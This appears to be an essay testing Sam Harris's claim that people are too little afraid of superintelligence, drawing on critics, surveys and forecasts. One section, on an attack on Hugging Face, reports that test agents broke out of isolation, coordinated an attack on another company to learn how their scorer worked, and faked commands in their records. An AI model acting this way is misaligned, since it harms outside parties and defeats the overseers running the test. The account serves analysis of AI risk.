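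The figures for sex and education fit Harris's claim, but those for age mostly don't. People aged 30 to 44 are five times as likely to be excited as people over 65, but just as likely to be scared. YouGov's 2023 survey fits his claim even less well. Among people who used AI tools often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults, 80% were concerned about AI and 35% were excited about it. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both.

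All of this is indirect evidence, because being excited about new technology is different from enjoying the thought that it will kill you. Closer evidence comes from *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), in which Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, although they remained more concerned about immediate harms. So warnings about AI can have an effect even though the subject is familiar from science fiction. But the experiments measured the concern readers stated, not whether they enjoyed the headlines or felt afraid.

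No one seems to have tested Harris's second claim directly. A fair test would give everyone the same account of human extinction, with the same probability, date and number of deaths, but tell some readers that a superintelligence caused it and others that a virus did. Researchers would measure how much each reader enjoyed the account and how afraid it made them. If Harris is right, readers of the AI version should enjoy it more and be less afraid. To find out whether enjoyment is what reduces the fear, researchers would also need to test an AI version too dull to enjoy and see whether its readers were more afraid.

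## Whether more fear would be right

Harris's third premise, that people should be more afraid, depends on the danger being real and on fear doing some good. Critics have disputed both, though hardly any of them mention Harris. Most were arguing with the AI companies or with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length for worrying about AI.

### Fun as a reason for doubt

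On 29 October 2016, a month after TED released Harris's talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb and published the text on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He never mentions Harris, but he too had noticed that the subject is fun. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is "fun to think about, interesting", and out of reach of experiment. Unlike Harris, who thought the fun kept people from fearing a real danger, Cegłowski thought it drew clever people into believing in an imaginary one.

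Unlike Harris, Cegłowski felt the fear. In his twenties he often drove home through the Vermont forest listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about superintelligence gave him the same feeling. He concluded that he was easily persuaded and shouldn't trust the feeling, and he didn't believe the stories. Harris does believe the danger is real but doesn't feel afraid, so neither man's feelings are much of a guide to the danger.

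Cegłowski recommended judging strange claims from the outside as well as on their merits. If people in robes give you an irrefutable case that a UFO will arrive in two years, they are still probably a cult. He thought that belief in superintelligence resembled a religion, with an all-powerful being, a feeling of urgency and a need for money. This warning is sensible for anyone who can't check the arguments, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In his own opening story, physicists wondered before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The idea sounded like science fiction, and they settled it by calculation. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, which is a reason to be unsure rather than calm.

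Cegłowski also objected to the argument itself. Harris drew a line of intelligence running from a chicken to John von Neumann and far beyond. Cegłowski replied to Bostrom's version that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can keep increasing. He doubted that a machine could easily improve itself, since a brain has no separate part for skill at brain surgery that a surgeon could operate on. He also expected a young AI to need years of experience at human speed. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden leap, but not to doubt that machines will eventually surpass people. He also argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they could hardly get a machine's ethics right with only one chance. This argument helps Harris, because it is reassuring only if nobody ever builds the machine.

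Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, argued in the magazine that AI is not an existential threat. Torres (2017) quoted and answered his main claims, none of which mentions Harris, in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Shermer thought most prophecies of doom wrongly assume that computers will be like people, since no programmer would bother to make one vengeful. He also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI can't want anything until it has feelings. Torres replied that a bulldozer needs no feelings to wreck a city if someone wedges its throttle forward. Harris had said much the same on stage, where he called malicious robots a caricature.

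Shermer's other claim is harder to answer. He expected AI to improve gradually, like most technologies, leaving "time enough" to see a superintelligence coming. Torres objected that AI, unlike a car, can build a better version of itself, and estimated that a simulated human brain could earn a doctorate in under five minutes. That estimate implies roughly the same millionfold speedup that Harris used and has the same weakness. Torres ended by asking for "thoughtful caution", which is milder than fear.

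The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that disaster scenarios can always find a "worried, technophobic, or morbidly fascinated audience". Morbid fascination is close to what Harris calls fun. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, which doesn't name Harris either, Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. People like to dominate because natural selection made them competitive, and a machine need not share that wish. This doesn't answer Harris's ant analogy, since builders can destroy an anthill without wanting to dominate the ants.

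Pinker's second argument was about machines that do harm by accident. He called such scenarios self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand what people meant by an order. For Pinker, understanding what people mean is part of being intelligent. But his first argument, that being intelligent isn't the same as wanting something, undermines this one, because a machine can understand exactly what people want without having the goal of doing it.

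He also trusted the safety culture of rich countries, where deaths in industry, homes and transport fell by more than 95 percent from their twentieth-century peaks. Engineers achieved this partly by studying accidents, but nobody would survive to study the kind of accident Harris is worried about.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, still raised this objection after the alarm of September 2026. When Lehmann (2026) asked him about media hysteria in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he described the public's fear as one of systems that "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and rise up to wipe out humanity, and called this "complete and absolute nonsense". Kaplan was responding to the whole public debate, and Harris could agree with him about that story, because Harris's own scenario doesn't need machines to come alive or resent anyone.

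Newport (2026) made a stronger claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, again without naming Harris. He wrote that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to solve this by programming better versions of themselves. Newport called that a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, when I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion that Harris also relies on. The idea could still be right despite its age, and Newport's better argument is that many key inventions are still missing. The strength of that argument depends on how soon they might arrive.

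### How far off it is

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked other researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% answered "more than 25 years". Arguing against Bostrom, he called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about the threat, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". In a friendly response on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom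 to Donald Trump, but he didn't address the objection that his survey had left out the danger.

In his talk, Harris had already dismissed the argument that AI's dangers are too far off to worry about as a "total non sequitur". He called Andrew Ng's line about overpopulation on Mars the Silicon Valley version of "don't worry your pretty little head about it". He then showed the audience fifty years laid out in months, alongside how long the iPhone and *The Simpsons* had existed, to show that fifty years isn't long.

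Harris's phrase "total non sequitur" goes too far. A distant danger can still be real, but its distance affects what people should do now and how frightened they should be. Ng's joke was sensible in one respect. In 2016 nobody knew what kind of machine might become generally intelligent, so it was reasonable to think that some of the work on making it safe could wait.

Ten years later, the people building AI expect it much sooner. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports Legg's provisional estimate. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the mental work an ordinary person can. His fellow founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

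Both men lead AI companies and have reasons to sound confident, but recent forecasts like theirs have held up fairly well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while professional forecasters, the public and most AI experts had expected too little. What the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast, general intelligence would arrive in two to nine years. A rule drawn from such short forecasts may not hold for longer ones, but even nine years would be less than the 25 years that Etzioni thought too distant to foresee.

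These forecasts, though, only estimate when the technology will arrive, not how likely it is to kill anyone. Legg's minimal AGI is also much weaker than the superintelligence Harris worries about. The estimates remove most of the reassurance people took from thinking the technology was far off, but they don't refute Pinker's argument.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found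 a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had figured out within hours how to generate the answers, but they believed the program would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents broke the rules to get round this check, which, as the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never built.

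This is awkward for Pinker. He found it hard to believe that a machine could be both brilliant and capable of an elementary blunder, but these agents were both. He expected testing to catch dangerous behaviour before it could do harm, but here the harm happened during a test. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, so understanding what people wanted was not enough to make them do it. They did not need a human lust for power either. OpenAI was trying to measure how well the agents could hack, while the agents were trying to get a passing score, and that fairly small difference was enough to cause an attack on another company. Harris had warned in 2016 about "the slightest divergence" between the goals of machines and people.

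The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents wanted a better score, and Wijk and colleagues describe no plan to hurt anyone. To threaten humanity, agents would need goals that lasted beyond a test, the ability to hide from people looking for them, and control over something that could kill on a huge scale. The agents practised tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked commands, but these were small trials meant to fool the scorer. The investigators looked mostly at one week in July and left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, though they said these agents were often unreliable.

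Newport blamed OpenAI, which he compared to a firm that puts a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate and hopes one will go long enough without crashing to win a contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, not catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was far more alarmed. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), he said that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as a story. Both men could be right, since a company's carelessness can lead agents to behave as pessimists predicted. Mowshowitz's remark also shows why it is wrong to reject a danger because it resembles fiction, since something very like the fiction happened.

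It was also funny in places. When one agent found the others, its reasoning began "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Harris would probably say that finding this funny is the problem.

### Whether fear would help

Even people who accept the danger may think that talking about it does harm. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote just after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had called for AI development to slow down. She argued that whatever these men believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms, such as those from data centres and AI weapons. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Her targets were executives and billionaires rather than worried podcasters, but her complaint would apply to anyone who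 asks for more fear of superintelligence. The editors of *Nature* had already made this complaint in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes in discussing such critics.

If the complaint is true of ordinary readers, people who hear more about extinction should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments with readers in the United States and Britain. Each reader saw five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised readers' ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms as well, by 0.18 points on a five-point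 scale, whereas distraction would have lowered them.

The second experiment was less clear. Readers who saw headlines about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop. A post on LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the study and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a little too strong, but the evidence does count against the distraction claim.

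Lennard could reply that she was talking about powerful people. A survey of readers can't show whether executives bring up extinction to change the subject, or whether politicians spend less time on data centres after a week of headlines about extinction. Still, extinction warnings don't have to help the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* uses them against the companies, alongside the other harms.

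Fear might also fail to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. If they are right, some of Harris's listeners may be avoiding the subject rather than enjoying it, and a more frightening talk could make them avoid it sooner. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

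A real attack got politicians' attention. On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Chris Painter, president of METR, the organisation behind the Hugging Face investigation, testified that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The hearing suggests that alarm can lead to action when there is a particular event to investigate, but it doesn't show that a general dread of superintelligence would do the same.

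Harris described how fear could make things worse. He said in the talk that "even mere rumors" of a breakthrough in superintelligence "could cause our species to go berserk". The governments he had in mind would be afraid of a rival owning the machine, which would make them want to build it first, whereas fear of the machine itself would make them want to slow down. Harris gave his audience reasons for both fears, since he also told them how much a six-month lead would be worth. Even the Manhattan Project, his model for a joint effort on safety, began partly because scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

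Critics who reject the idea of superintelligence altogether think that belief in it has already made the people trying to build it reckless. Newport argued that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way, citing the Hugging Face attack. Cegłowski made a similar charge in 2016, saying that people who are convinced a scheming superintelligence is coming start to behave like one. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Governments can overreact too. Pinker blamed panics about suitcase bombs and homemade bioweapons for pushing them into collecting people's phone records, which he thought had not significantly improved security.

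Yet the call to slow down that Lennard distrusted came from Altman, Amodei and Musk, who were all in the AI race. Harris had told his audience in 2016 that there was no brake to pull. If the three meant what they said, fear of AI had made them want to slow down, though each still had to worry about the others.
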